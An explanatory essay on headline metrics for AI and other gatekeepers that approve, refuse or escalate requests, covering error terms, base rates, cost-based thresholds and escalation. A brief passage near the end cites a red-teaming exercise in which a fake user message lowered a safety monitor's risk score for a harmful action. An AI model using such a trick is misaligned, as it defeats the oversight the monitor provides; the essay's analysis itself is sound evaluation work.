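# Choosing headline metrics for AI systems that grant or withhold authorisation

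## The two errors a gatekeeper can make

A gatekeeper is a computer system that decides whether to allow what a person or program has requested, such as an action, answer, loan, treatment or referral. A bank's scoring model accepts or rejects a loan application, a chatbot answers or declines a question, a safety check in a coding tool runs or blocks a command, and an insurer's software approves a scan or holds it up. Fingerprint readers and virus scanners are older gatekeepers, and much of the vocabulary for measuring gatekeepers comes from them and from medical testing.

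Every gatekeeper can approve or refuse a request. Some can also escalate by passing the request to a human or to a check that uses more resources. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with all three outputs. Claude Code is an agent, an AI model that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks each risky action the agent attempts. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

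To judge a decision, an evaluator also needs the truth about the request. A request is forbidden if the governing policy or the true facts say that the gatekeeper should refuse it, and legitimate if the gatekeeper should approve it. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Forbidden request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| **Gatekeeper approves** | wrongful approval | correct approval |
| **Gatekeeper refuses** | correct refusal | wrongful refusal |

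The wrongful approval rate is the share of forbidden requests that the gatekeeper approves, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither changes just because more forbidden requests arrive. Escalated requests do not belong in any cell of the table until someone decides them. A gatekeeper that escalates every hard case can have very low error rates on the rest, so an evaluator who leaves escalations out of the table should at least report how many there were.

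The bottom row can be hard to fill. Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, notes that a lender eventually learns who was a good or bad risk only among the applicants it accepted. Both error rates also depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because each divides by a column total that includes them. Hand therefore assesses loan-application models by the "bad rate amongst accepts", the share of accepted applicants who default, which can be calculated from the top row alone. This differs from the wrongful approval rate, and a lender could push it close to zero by accepting almost nobody.

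### "False positive" means opposite things

Most fields call the two errors false positives and false negatives. Which is which depends on the outcome that the field treats as positive.

In computer security, a positive is an alarm. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as classing benign activity as malicious, which at a gate is a wrongful refusal. In biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces or fingerprints, NIST uses the term the other way round. A positive there is a match, so in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* a false positive is a stranger unlocking your phone. The meaning can reverse even within biometrics. A 2021 NIST report on face recognition at airports distinguishes systems where a person is expected to be in the database, such as one admitting staff to an office, from systems where a person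 is expected not to be, such as one checking for compulsive gamblers at a casino. At the casino, a match is a reason to refuse entry, so a false positive turns away a customer who was entitled to enter.

Credit scoring has no settled convention for which class is the positive. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) treats default as the positive, so rejecting a customer who would have repaid is a false positive. *Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016) treats a good customer as the positive, so the same mistake is a false negative.

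| Field | The "positive" | Name for a wrongful approval | Name for a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | an alarm | false negative, miss | false positive, false alarm |
| Biometrics (access) | a match | false positive, false match, false acceptance | false negative, false non-match, false rejection |
| Medicine (a test that decides who gets a referral) | signs of disease | false positive | false negative |
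| Credit, one convention | a default | false negative | false positive |
| Credit, the other | a good customer | false positive | false negative |

Medicine also has names for the two success rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, according to the standard screening table reproduced by HealthKnowledge, a British public health training site. The medical row of the table above applies only where a positive test gives access to care. If a positive test bars someone from giving blood, the two names swap in that row.

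The terms "type 1 error" and "type 2 error" are also ambiguous. *Spotlight on security*, by the antivirus-testing firm AV-Comparatives, calls a harmless file flagged as malware a type 1 error. Parnes's *Modeling operational risk for good and bad bank loans* calls the corresponding mistake in lending, rejecting a healthy borrower, a type II error. AI developers have tended to follow the security usage. Anthropic, for example, counts a dangerous action that gets through as a false negative. "Wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" are clearer because they describe what happened to the request.

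### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all incoming requests that are forbidden. It is often very low, which makes seemingly good error rates misleading.

Suppose that 100,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are forbidden, a base rate of 0.1%. The gatekeeper has a wrongful approval rate of 10% and a wrongful refusal rate of 1%:

| | Forbidden | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
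| **Refused** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 refusals (about 8%) are correct. The gatekeeper turns away roughly eleven legitimate requests for every forbidden one it stops. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.99%. A gatekeeper that approved every request would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, even though it would stop no forbidden requests.

Now keep the gatekeeper as it is and raise the base rate to 10%. It correctly refuses 9,000 forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 900 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its refusals are correct. Its accuracy falls slightly, to 98.1%, but the gate that approves everything is now down at 90%. The two error rates have not moved. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $a$ the wrongful approval rate and $r$ the wrongful refusal rate, Bayes' theorem gives

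$$\text{share of refusals that are correct} = \frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + (1-b)\,r}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the term $(1-b)\,r$ swamps the rest unless $r$ is tiny too.

People reasoning by intuition tend to ignore how rare an event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Improving detection does little to raise that share when false alarms far outnumber real ones. Axelsson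 expected that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, which would make even a good detection rate of little use.

Axelsson said his assumptions about traffic were guesses, but his arithmetic has held up, and detectors still raise too many false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000.

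### Scores and operating points

Most gatekeepers reach a decision in two steps. They first compute a score, such as an estimated probability that the request is forbidden, and then compare it with a threshold. Above the threshold they refuse. (Credit scorecards and fingerprint readers usually run the other way, with high scores for the people they should let in, so raising the threshold there means refusing more.)

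The quality of the scores is separate from the placement of the threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A pressure between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no cut-off avoids both errors. Better evidence would shrink this overlap, whereas moving the cut-off only trades one error for the other.

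Swets and colleagues also give illustrative numbers for breast cancer. If a clinic orders follow-up whenever the estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, it finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If it lowers the threshold to 2%, it finds 95 cancers and alarms 50 healthy women. Only the threshold has changed, and the evidence is as good as before. They add that a decision-maker can set several thresholds on one probability and attach a graded action to each. This is a natural way to build escalation into a system, which can approve low scores, refuse high ones and send those in between to a human.

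Each threshold setting gives a pair of error rates, called an operating point. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from the signal detection theory of the 1950s, shows all the operating points that one set of scores allows. The horizontal axis is the wrongful refusal rate, and the vertical axis is the share of forbidden requests that the gatekeeper correctly refuses. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the gatekeeper refuses nothing. Lowering the threshold makes the gatekeeper refuse more forbidden requests and more legitimate ones, so the curve climbs to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the gatekeeper refuses everything. Scores that carry no information give a straight diagonal, and better scores make the curve bulge further towards the top left. The gatekeeper in the worked example has a wrongful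 refusal rate of 1% and correctly refuses 90% of forbidden requests. At a base rate as low as Axelsson's, only the operating points at the extreme left edge of the curve are useful.

Two gatekeepers with different error rates may have equally good scores. If one has 10% wrongful approvals and 1% wrongful refusals, and another has 4% and 5%, they could be the same model at two thresholds.

A bankruptcy model shows how much the choice of threshold alone can change the results. *A New Methodology for Estimating Internal Credit Risk and Bankruptcy Prediction* (2015) uses the model to sort firms into rating classes and compares three placements of the boundaries between them. Classing a bankrupt firm as sound is equivalent to a wrongful approval.

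| Setting | Bankrupt firms classed as sound | Sound firms classed as bankrupt | Accuracy on the paper's data | Accuracy if 2% of firms went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 18% | 0.9% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| Second | 4% | 5% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Third | 0.16% | 21.7% | 91.4% | 78.7% |

On the paper's own data, the second setting is the most accurate and the first is the least. But bankruptcies made up 2,392 of the 3,932 cases, about 61%, a share no lender would see among its applicants. The last column applies the same error rates to a population with a 2% bankruptcy rate, where the first setting is the most accurate. Anyone who chose a setting by its accuracy on the original data would not get the most accurate one for that population, and whether accuracy is the right thing to maximise is a separate question.

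### What a headline metric is for

Two error rates, a base rate and a whole curve are a lot to report at once, so most gatekeepers have a headline metric, the one number people mainly use to report, rank or accept them. Ng (2018) explains the appeal in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineering teams. Suppose classifier A has a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, while B has 98% and 85%. Precision is the share of the items a classifier flags that it was right to flag, and recall is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag. Neither classifier is obviously better, but the F1 score, a kind of average of the two measures, is 92.4% for A and 91.0% for B, so the team can choose A and move on. A single metric also helps the team detect gains too small to notice by using the app, which matters because a team may try dozens of ideas on one product, many worth only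 a tenth of a percentage point each.

Besides ranking models, a metric gives a team a shared target. The team will usually keep whichever version of the model scores highest on it, even if training minimised some smoother quantity. Accuracy is the usual choice, although it counts both errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, with a share above 50%.

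A headline metric can also be a condition of acceptance. In 2023 Biometric Update reported that a draft NIST standard would lower the maximum false match rate for biometric logins from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. This cap limits only wrongful approvals, so a buyer who cares about locked-out users needs a second metric.

Google's *Measuring success* advises teams to compare models on a single metric and to set separate "acceptability goals" that a model has to meet before use. A fraud detector, for example, might maximise recall while keeping precision above a fixed floor. Ng describes the same scheme under different names, using a voice assistant that should miss as few calls to wake as possible while waking falsely no more than once in 24 hours. This works well when the team knows where to set the limit, but setting it requires a judgement about how much of one error to tolerate in order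 to reduce the other.

Ng also gives an example of a metric that leaves that judgement out. Of two classifiers for a cat-picture app, the more accurate one occasionally lets a pornographic image through. Users would find that unacceptable, so accuracy ranks the wrong classifier first. Ng's remedy is a new metric that heavily penalises letting such images through. This leaves open how heavy the penalty should be and when an evaluator can rely on the resulting single number to identify the better gatekeeper.

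## How the costs of the two errors set the decision rule

We can use decision theory to turn the size of the penalty into a threshold. Let a wrongful approval cost $A$ and a wrongful refusal cost $R$, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is forbidden. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the decision with the lower expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

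Approving does harm only if the request is forbidden, so its expected cost is $pA$. Refusing does harm only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is $(1-p)R$. The gatekeeper should therefore approve when

$$pA < (1-p)R$$

Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p(A+R) < R$, and so

$$p < \frac{R}{A+R}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio $A/R$, so setting it doesn't require estimating either cost in absolute terms. Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, which Elkan notes is the threshold implicit in learning algorithms that maximise accuracy. If $A = 100R$, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and the gatekeeper should refuse a request that is 98% likely to be legitimate. Approving 100 such requests lets through two forbidden ones, at a cost of $200R$, while refusing them all costs $98R$.

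Correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that the rule still holds if, for each kind of request, we subtract the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the mistake. $A$ is then how much worse it is to approve a forbidden request than to refuse it, and $R$ is how much worse it is to refuse a legitimate request than to approve it.

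### Checking the costs and the probabilities

For a set of costs to be coherent, Elkan also requires each mistake to cost more than the correct decision on the same request. If refusing a legitimate request were no worse than approving it, the best policy would be to refuse everything, and a model would add nothing. All the costs must also be measured from the same baseline, such as the owner's position before the decision. Suppose a shop expects to make 10 dollars on an order. If it records refusing the order as a 10-dollar loss and approving it as a 10-dollar gain, $R$ comes to 20 dollars, twice the real difference. Elkan found a baseline error in a published cost matrix for loan applicants.

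The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A gatekeeper is calibrated if, among all the requests to which it assigns a 1% probability of being forbidden, about one in a hundred is forbidden, and likewise at every other value. A model can rank requests well without being calibrated. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, a simple classification method that tends to rank examples correctly but give them probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For models like this, Ling and Sheng describe an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. It needs only a correct ranking and enough forbidden examples near the threshold to tell one setting from the next.

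A change in the base rate also makes scores miscalibrated. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of forbidden and legitimate requests, then deploys it where 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden. Elkan derives a correction from Bayes' theorem. A score of 50% on the balanced data corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, and a request has to score about 91% before its true probability reaches the 1% threshold. Applying that threshold to the raw scores would mean refusing many requests whose true probability is below 1%. The correction assumes that forbidden requests have become rarer but otherwise look the same, which may not hold if the people making them adapt.

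### Comparing two gatekeepers

The same costs can rank whole gatekeepers. With $b$, $a$ and $r$ again standing for the base rate, the wrongful approval rate and the wrongful refusal rate,

$$\text{expected cost per request} = b\,a\,A + (1-b)\,r\,R$$

Medical researchers use a rearrangement of this sum called net benefit.

The table gives the cost of 1,000 requests, in multiples of $R$, for the two gates compared earlier when $A = 100R$. The lenient gate has 10% wrongful approvals and 1% wrongful refusals, and the strict gate has 4% wrongful approvals and 5% wrongful refusals.

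| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient gate | 20 | 1,009 |
| Strict gate | 54 | 445 |
| Approve everything | 100 | 10,000 |
| Refuse everything | 999 | 900 |

The lenient gate results in the smallest loss when the base rate is low, and the strict gate does when it is high. At the high base rate, the lenient gate results in a larger loss than refusing everything, even though 98.1% of its decisions are correct.

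To find the cost ratio at which two gates are equally good, set their expected costs equal. With subscript 1 for the lenient gate and 2 for the strict one,

$$b\,a_1A + (1-b)\,r_1R = b\,a_2A + (1-b)\,r_2R$$

and solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{A}{R} = \frac{(1-b)(r_2 - r_1)}{b\,(a_1 - a_2)}$$

At a base rate of 0.1% the break-even ratio is 666, so the strict gate is better only if a wrongful approval is more than 666 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At a base rate of 10% the ratio is 6. Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the number of forbidden requests has the same effect on the choice as doubling $A$. If one gate has lower rates of both errors, it is better at any cost ratio.

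An evaluator can also compare a gate with having no gate, which means approving every request. At a base rate of 0.1%, the lenient gate turns away about 11 legitimate requests for every forbidden one it stops, so it is better than no gate only if a wrongful approval is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful approval is only five times as bad, the owner would do better to switch the gate off.

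### When to escalate

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the theory of escalation to a 1970 paper by Chow. Escalation is usually called the "reject option", which is confusing here because the classifier is declining to decide, not refusing the request.

Suppose that a review costs $h$ and always reaches the right answer. Escalating then costs $h$ whatever $p$ is. Approving is cheaper than that when $pA < h$, and refusing is cheaper when $(1-p)R < h$. The gatekeeper should therefore escalate when

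$$\frac{h}{A} < p < 1 - \frac{h}{R}$$

This is the version of Chow's rule for unequal error costs in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011). Chow's original rule gives both errors the same cost, so the band is symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the band runs from 20% to 80%. With unequal costs, there is a band only if $h < AR/(A+R)$. When $A$ is far larger than $R$, that limit is just under $R$, so review can be worth having even if it costs almost as much as a wrongful refusal.

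Let a wrongful approval cost 500 dollars, a wrongful refusal 5 dollars and a review 1 dollar. The band runs from 0.2% to 80%, and four requests show how it works (expected costs in dollars):

| Probability of being forbidden | Approve | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 | Approve |
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 4.98 | 1.00 | Escalate |
| 5% | 25.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | Escalate |
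| 90% | 450.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Refuse |

Without a reviewer, the gate would refuse everything above 1%. With one, it refuses outright only above 80%.

This depends heavily on the reviewer being right. If the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten of the forbidden requests, the expected cost of a review rises to $1 + 50p$ dollars, and the band shrinks to between 0.22% and 7.3%. Above 7.3%, refusing the request is cheaper than sending it for review. An evaluator who assumes perfect review will recommend escalating many requests that the gate should refuse.

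The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes an older alternative that picks the two thresholds directly from the ROC curve by minimising total cost.

Language models may not follow the rule even when they have the numbers. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would find a comment toxic. They gave each model a clue with a stated accuracy, asked for its prediction, and then asked whether to act on that prediction or escalate. From the answers, they estimated the clue accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The estimates ranged from 53% to over 100%, where a value over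 100% means that the model mostly escalated however accurate the clue was. Larger models in a family were not consistently more or less cautious.

In a further test, a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so the models should have escalated whenever the accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default and 87% when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer. Training a small model to write out the cost calculation brought its share of right choices close to 100%. That share fell to about 84% when the researchers no longer stated the accuracy and the model had to estimate it, because its estimates were usually too high. Models can evidently be taught the arithmetic, and the main obstacle is then a poor estimate of $p$.

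Evaluators have begun to propose metrics for escalation. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines escalation precision as the share of escalations in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed that the action needed approval, and escalation recall as the share of cases requiring escalation in which the system escalated before acting. It adds a false-autonomy rate, the share of unauthorised actions that the system carried out without escalating, and an over-escalation rate, the share of cases it escalated although policy let it act alone. The paper proposes these metrics but reports no measurements. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they lack information, and combines the precision and recall of their questions in a single score, Ask-F1. An agent that asks fifty questions per task scores badly because almost all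 of them are irrelevant.

Low precision is not always a fault, however. In the example above, the gate should escalate requests with a 0.5% chance of being forbidden. Reviewing 200 of these costs 200 dollars and on average prevents one wrongful approval, which would have cost 500 dollars. If policy did not require approval for any of them, escalation precision would be 0.5%, and F1 would be about 1% even with perfect recall, but escalating them would still save money. Neither precision nor F1 includes the cost of a review, so setting a target for either can make a gate more expensive than it needs to be.

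Sometimes nobody can express the cost of a review in the same units as the cost of an error. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives. One limits the average error cost among the requests that the gate decides, and the other sets a minimum share of requests that it must decide. They prove that the best policy in both cases has the same form as Chow's. The gate decides the requests where its risk of error is low and sends the rest for review, and only the cut-off differs.

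### Capping one error

A cap on one error rate can also replace the cost ratio between the two errors. The idea comes from statistical testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) gave up on showing whether any single hypothesis was true and looked for rules that would seldom be wrong in the long run. Such a rule might reject a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times while rejecting false ones as often as possible. An evaluator can likewise set a maximum wrongful approval rate for a gatekeeper and choose the operating point within it that has the lowest wrongful refusal rate, or cap wrongful refusals and minimise wrongful approvals.

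Every cap on an error rate implies something about the relative costs of the two errors. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with one rare class, treats caps and costs as separate paradigms, but *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves the capped problem by way of the cost-based one. A 5% cap on wrongful approvals rules out the lenient gate and allows the strict one. At a base rate of 0.1%, that choice makes sense on cost grounds only if a wrongful approval is at least 666 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At a base rate of 10%, a ratio of 6 would justify it. Someone who sets the cap without knowing the base rate therefore does not know what cost ratio it implies.

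Still, a cap is often easier to defend. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, argues this using medical screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price precisely. A cap is also useful when the base rate $b$ is unknown or controlled by hostile users, because expected cost cannot be calculated without $b$, while the wrongful approval rate does not depend on it, provided the forbidden requests resemble the ones in the test. A cap also suits cases where a law fixes the limit, or where the people who suffer an error want a guarantee rather than a good average.

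A cost ratio is easier to defend than a cap on wrongful approvals when both errors can be priced in the same unit and the owner can observe the base rate, as with card fraud. A cap there could force the bank to refuse thousands of good payments to stop one small fraud. Reducing wrongful approvals below the cap also doesn't improve a gate's ranking. Gates with wrongful approval rates of 4.9% and 0.1% both meet a 5% cap, so their ranking depends only on their wrongful refusal rates.

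A system that meets an error cap on its training data may exceed it in use. Huang simulated a screening test tuned to catch 95% of cases with as few false alarms as possible, and on new data it caught less than 95% on average. The fitting procedure selects the combination of measurements that performs best in the sample, and some of that performance is luck. Huang's remedy is to shift the threshold so that the test meets the target either on average or with high probability. Separate test data is a simpler safeguard for an evaluator, but it takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a gate wrongly approves less than 1% of forbidden requests, the evaluator needs to see it refuse about 300 randomly drawn ones without a miss.

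### Whose costs, and how anyone knows them

Evaluators rarely know $A$ and $R$ precisely, as the cost rule assumes, but choosing between two gates seldom requires precision. If the break-even ratio is 666 and the evaluator is sure only that the true ratio lies between 20 and 200, the lenient gate is better. At a base rate of 1%, however, the break-even ratio for the same two gates is 66, which falls inside that range, so the evaluator has to learn more about the costs or leave the choice open.

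Criminal law has long compared harms that may seem too different to compare. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a court is a gatekeeper that "approves" a defendant by acquitting, this ratio makes a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful approval. The formula then gives a threshold of 10/11, so the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

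Blackstone's ratio is about how bad the two errors are, and it would be a mistake to use it as a target for how many of each to make. A court could move closer to ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction by acquitting some guilty people at random, which would protect no innocent person. The number is also disputed, and high courts in different US states have endorsed different ratios. Neyman and Pearson also used the example of a criminal trial, and thought the right balance between the errors depended on whether the punishment was death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

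Defenders of the cost rule can reply that any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody names it. A gate that refuses when the probability that approval would be wrong exceeds $t$ behaves as if $A/R = (1-t)/t$, so a threshold of 5% implies that a wrongful approval is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. I think this reply is right, but it gives no reason to think that any particular ratio is fair.

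Costs also differ from one request to the next. Elkan gives an example for card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs 20 dollars, because it annoys the customer. With these values, the bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, and a 1,000-dollar payment if it is above 3.8%. The cost rule handles this difference by giving each request its own threshold. In an error rate, a missed 10-dollar fraud and a missed 1,000-dollar fraud count equally, so two gates with identical error rates can lose very different sums.

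The 20 dollars for annoying a customer covers only the bank's cost. A traveller whose card fails at a hotel desk may lose much more, and the calculation leaves that out. If the customer's own loss averages 100 dollars, adding it to $R$ raises the threshold for a 1,000-dollar payment from 3.8% to about 12%. The owner can include other people's losses in the formula but doesn't have to. When the owner bears the losses from wrongful approvals and other people bear most of the losses from wrongful refusals, a threshold based only on the owner's costs will tend to produce too many refusals.

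The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought a claim about a drug's toxicity needed stronger evidence than one about defective belt buckles. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others. The cost rule divides the work the same way, with the model supplying $p$ and the owner supplying $A$ and $R$.

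Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a value of $p$ also means accepting a hypothesis. The objection has some force for gatekeepers, because people have to label test requests as forbidden or legitimate before anyone can check calibration, and a labeller who fears one error more than the other will label doubtful cases to avoid it. The division of labour still puts the largest value judgement, the cost ratio, where others can see and dispute it, although it leaves other value judgements in $p$.

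### Vetoes that no score can outweigh

Two 2026 proposals allow no trade-offs on certain conditions. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that an action should go ahead only if it meets every required condition, however well it scores otherwise. In Lavi's example, an AI system proposes to disable a user's account. The account has repeated flags, a suspicious history and a high confidence score, but nobody has checked the context, and the signals could come from a hacked device or a campaign of false reports. A weighted score would allow the system to disable the account. Under Lavi's rule, the missing check blocks the action, and the system has to escalate or ask for more information.

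*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) makes a similar proposal and gives an example of what can go wrong without it. A rule in a software vendor's introductory documentation quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for login credentials scores 0.38 on that signal alone, so it gets through.

This is a good objection to arbitrary weights, but it need not apply to an expected-cost rule. If policy forbids any suspension without a context check, then a request for one is forbidden, so $p$ is close to 1 and the cost rule blocks it too. Zabolotnii also proves that a weighted score can reproduce vetoes exactly. Suppose each warning signal is either on or off, each occurs alone in at least one case, and the gate refuses when the weights of the signals that are on add up to at least a threshold. The score and the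 vetoes then agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one signal is enough for a refusal.

Zabolotnii tested this on 174 constructed cases of a coding agent trying to write files. With the vendor's example weights and threshold, the score approved 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, it matched the vetoes in every case. On a further set of cases, written by an AI model that had not seen the gate, the vetoes and the tuned score both approved the same 35 of 79 harmful actions. Some of those were disputable, but in most of the rest no detector flagged the problem, so there was nothing to trigger a veto.

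Vetoes do have an advantage against manipulation. Zabolotnii cites a red-teaming exercise in which a fake message from the user cut a monitor's average risk score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of 10. The message would not have changed a veto based on a separate record of permissions.

The weakness of vetoes is the cost of wrongful refusals, which Zabolotnii did not measure in real use. Ten independent vetoes that each misfire on 1% of legitimate requests will refuse almost 10% of them. A veto is therefore easiest to justify for a condition that the gatekeeper can check with near certainty, such as whether a required approval is on file. A detector that is often wrong is better treated as evidence about $p$, with the cost ratio determining whether its alarm is enough for a refusal.

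## What common single-number metrics assume about costs

An evaluator who knows the base rate and the cost ratio can rank gatekeepers by expected cost alone. Most published comparisons use a standard metric instead, often because it seems to need no judgement about costs. But any metric that combines the two errors into one number treats some quantity of wrongful refusals as equivalent to one wrongful approval, and that quantity is a cost ratio even if nobody chose it.

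Suppose two gates face the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. Gate A wrongly approves 5% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the legitimate ones. Gate B's rates are 30% and 1%.

| | Gate A | Gate B | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.05% | 98.71% | 99.00% |
| F1, refusal as the positive | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0 |
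| F1, approval as the positive | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 84.5% | 50% |

Gate B makes 25 more wrongful approvals than gate A and 891 fewer wrongful refusals. The two are therefore equally good if one wrongful approval is as bad as 891/25, or about 36, wrongful refusals. A is better above that ratio and B below it. B scores higher than A on accuracy and both versions of F1, but lower on balanced accuracy. Having no gate scores higher than either gate on accuracy and one version of F1.

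### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

In terms of the base rate $b$, the wrongful approval rate $a$ and the wrongful refusal rate $r$,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \big[\,b\,a + (1-b)\,r\,\big]$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. The error rate is the expected cost when both kinds of error cost 1, so accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1. Flores and colleagues think accuracy is meaningful only if the errors are equally bad, the base rate is stable and people agree on the trade-off. They point out that in criminal sentencing, accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

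Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{a + r}{2}$$

Expected cost multiplies $a$ by $bA$ and $r$ by $(1-b)R$. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, so it assumes that $bA = (1-b)R$, or $A/R = (1-b)/b$. This ratio is 99 in the example, 999 at a base rate of 0.1% and 9 at a base rate of 10%. Under this assumption, approving everything would do as much harm as refusing everything. Balanced accuracy suits a gate for which that is roughly true, or an evaluator who wants a quick summary of the two rates without knowing the base rate.

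The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the maximum of $1 - a - r$ over all thresholds, rests on the same assumption. Hand (2009) calls both this assumption and the assumption of equal costs almost certainly inappropriate in *Measuring classifier performance*, because people adopt them for convenience without considering how bad the errors are.

An evaluator can also use balanced accuracy without realising it, because accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a test set that is half forbidden and half legitimate. On such a set, gate A would have an accuracy of 92.5% and gate B 84.5%. An evaluator who picked A for its higher accuracy and deployed it at a base rate of 1% would in effect be assuming a cost ratio of 99. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies from samples with different base rates generally makes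 no sense.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* proposes a weighted accuracy that makes the cost ratio explicit. Each forbidden request gets a weight of $A/(A+R)$ and each legitimate one $R/(A+R)$, and the metric is the share of the total weight that the gate decides correctly. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising expected cost. Ordinary accuracy is the special case where the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 10, gate A scores 90.5% and gate B 96.3%. At 100, gate A scores 92.5% and gate B 84.4%.

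### F1

With refusal as the positive class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct refusals}}{2 \times \text{correct refusals} + \text{wrongful refusals} + \text{wrongful approvals}}$$

*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual criticisms of F1: it ignores correct approvals, it changes if the two classes swap roles, and it treats both kinds of error as equal.

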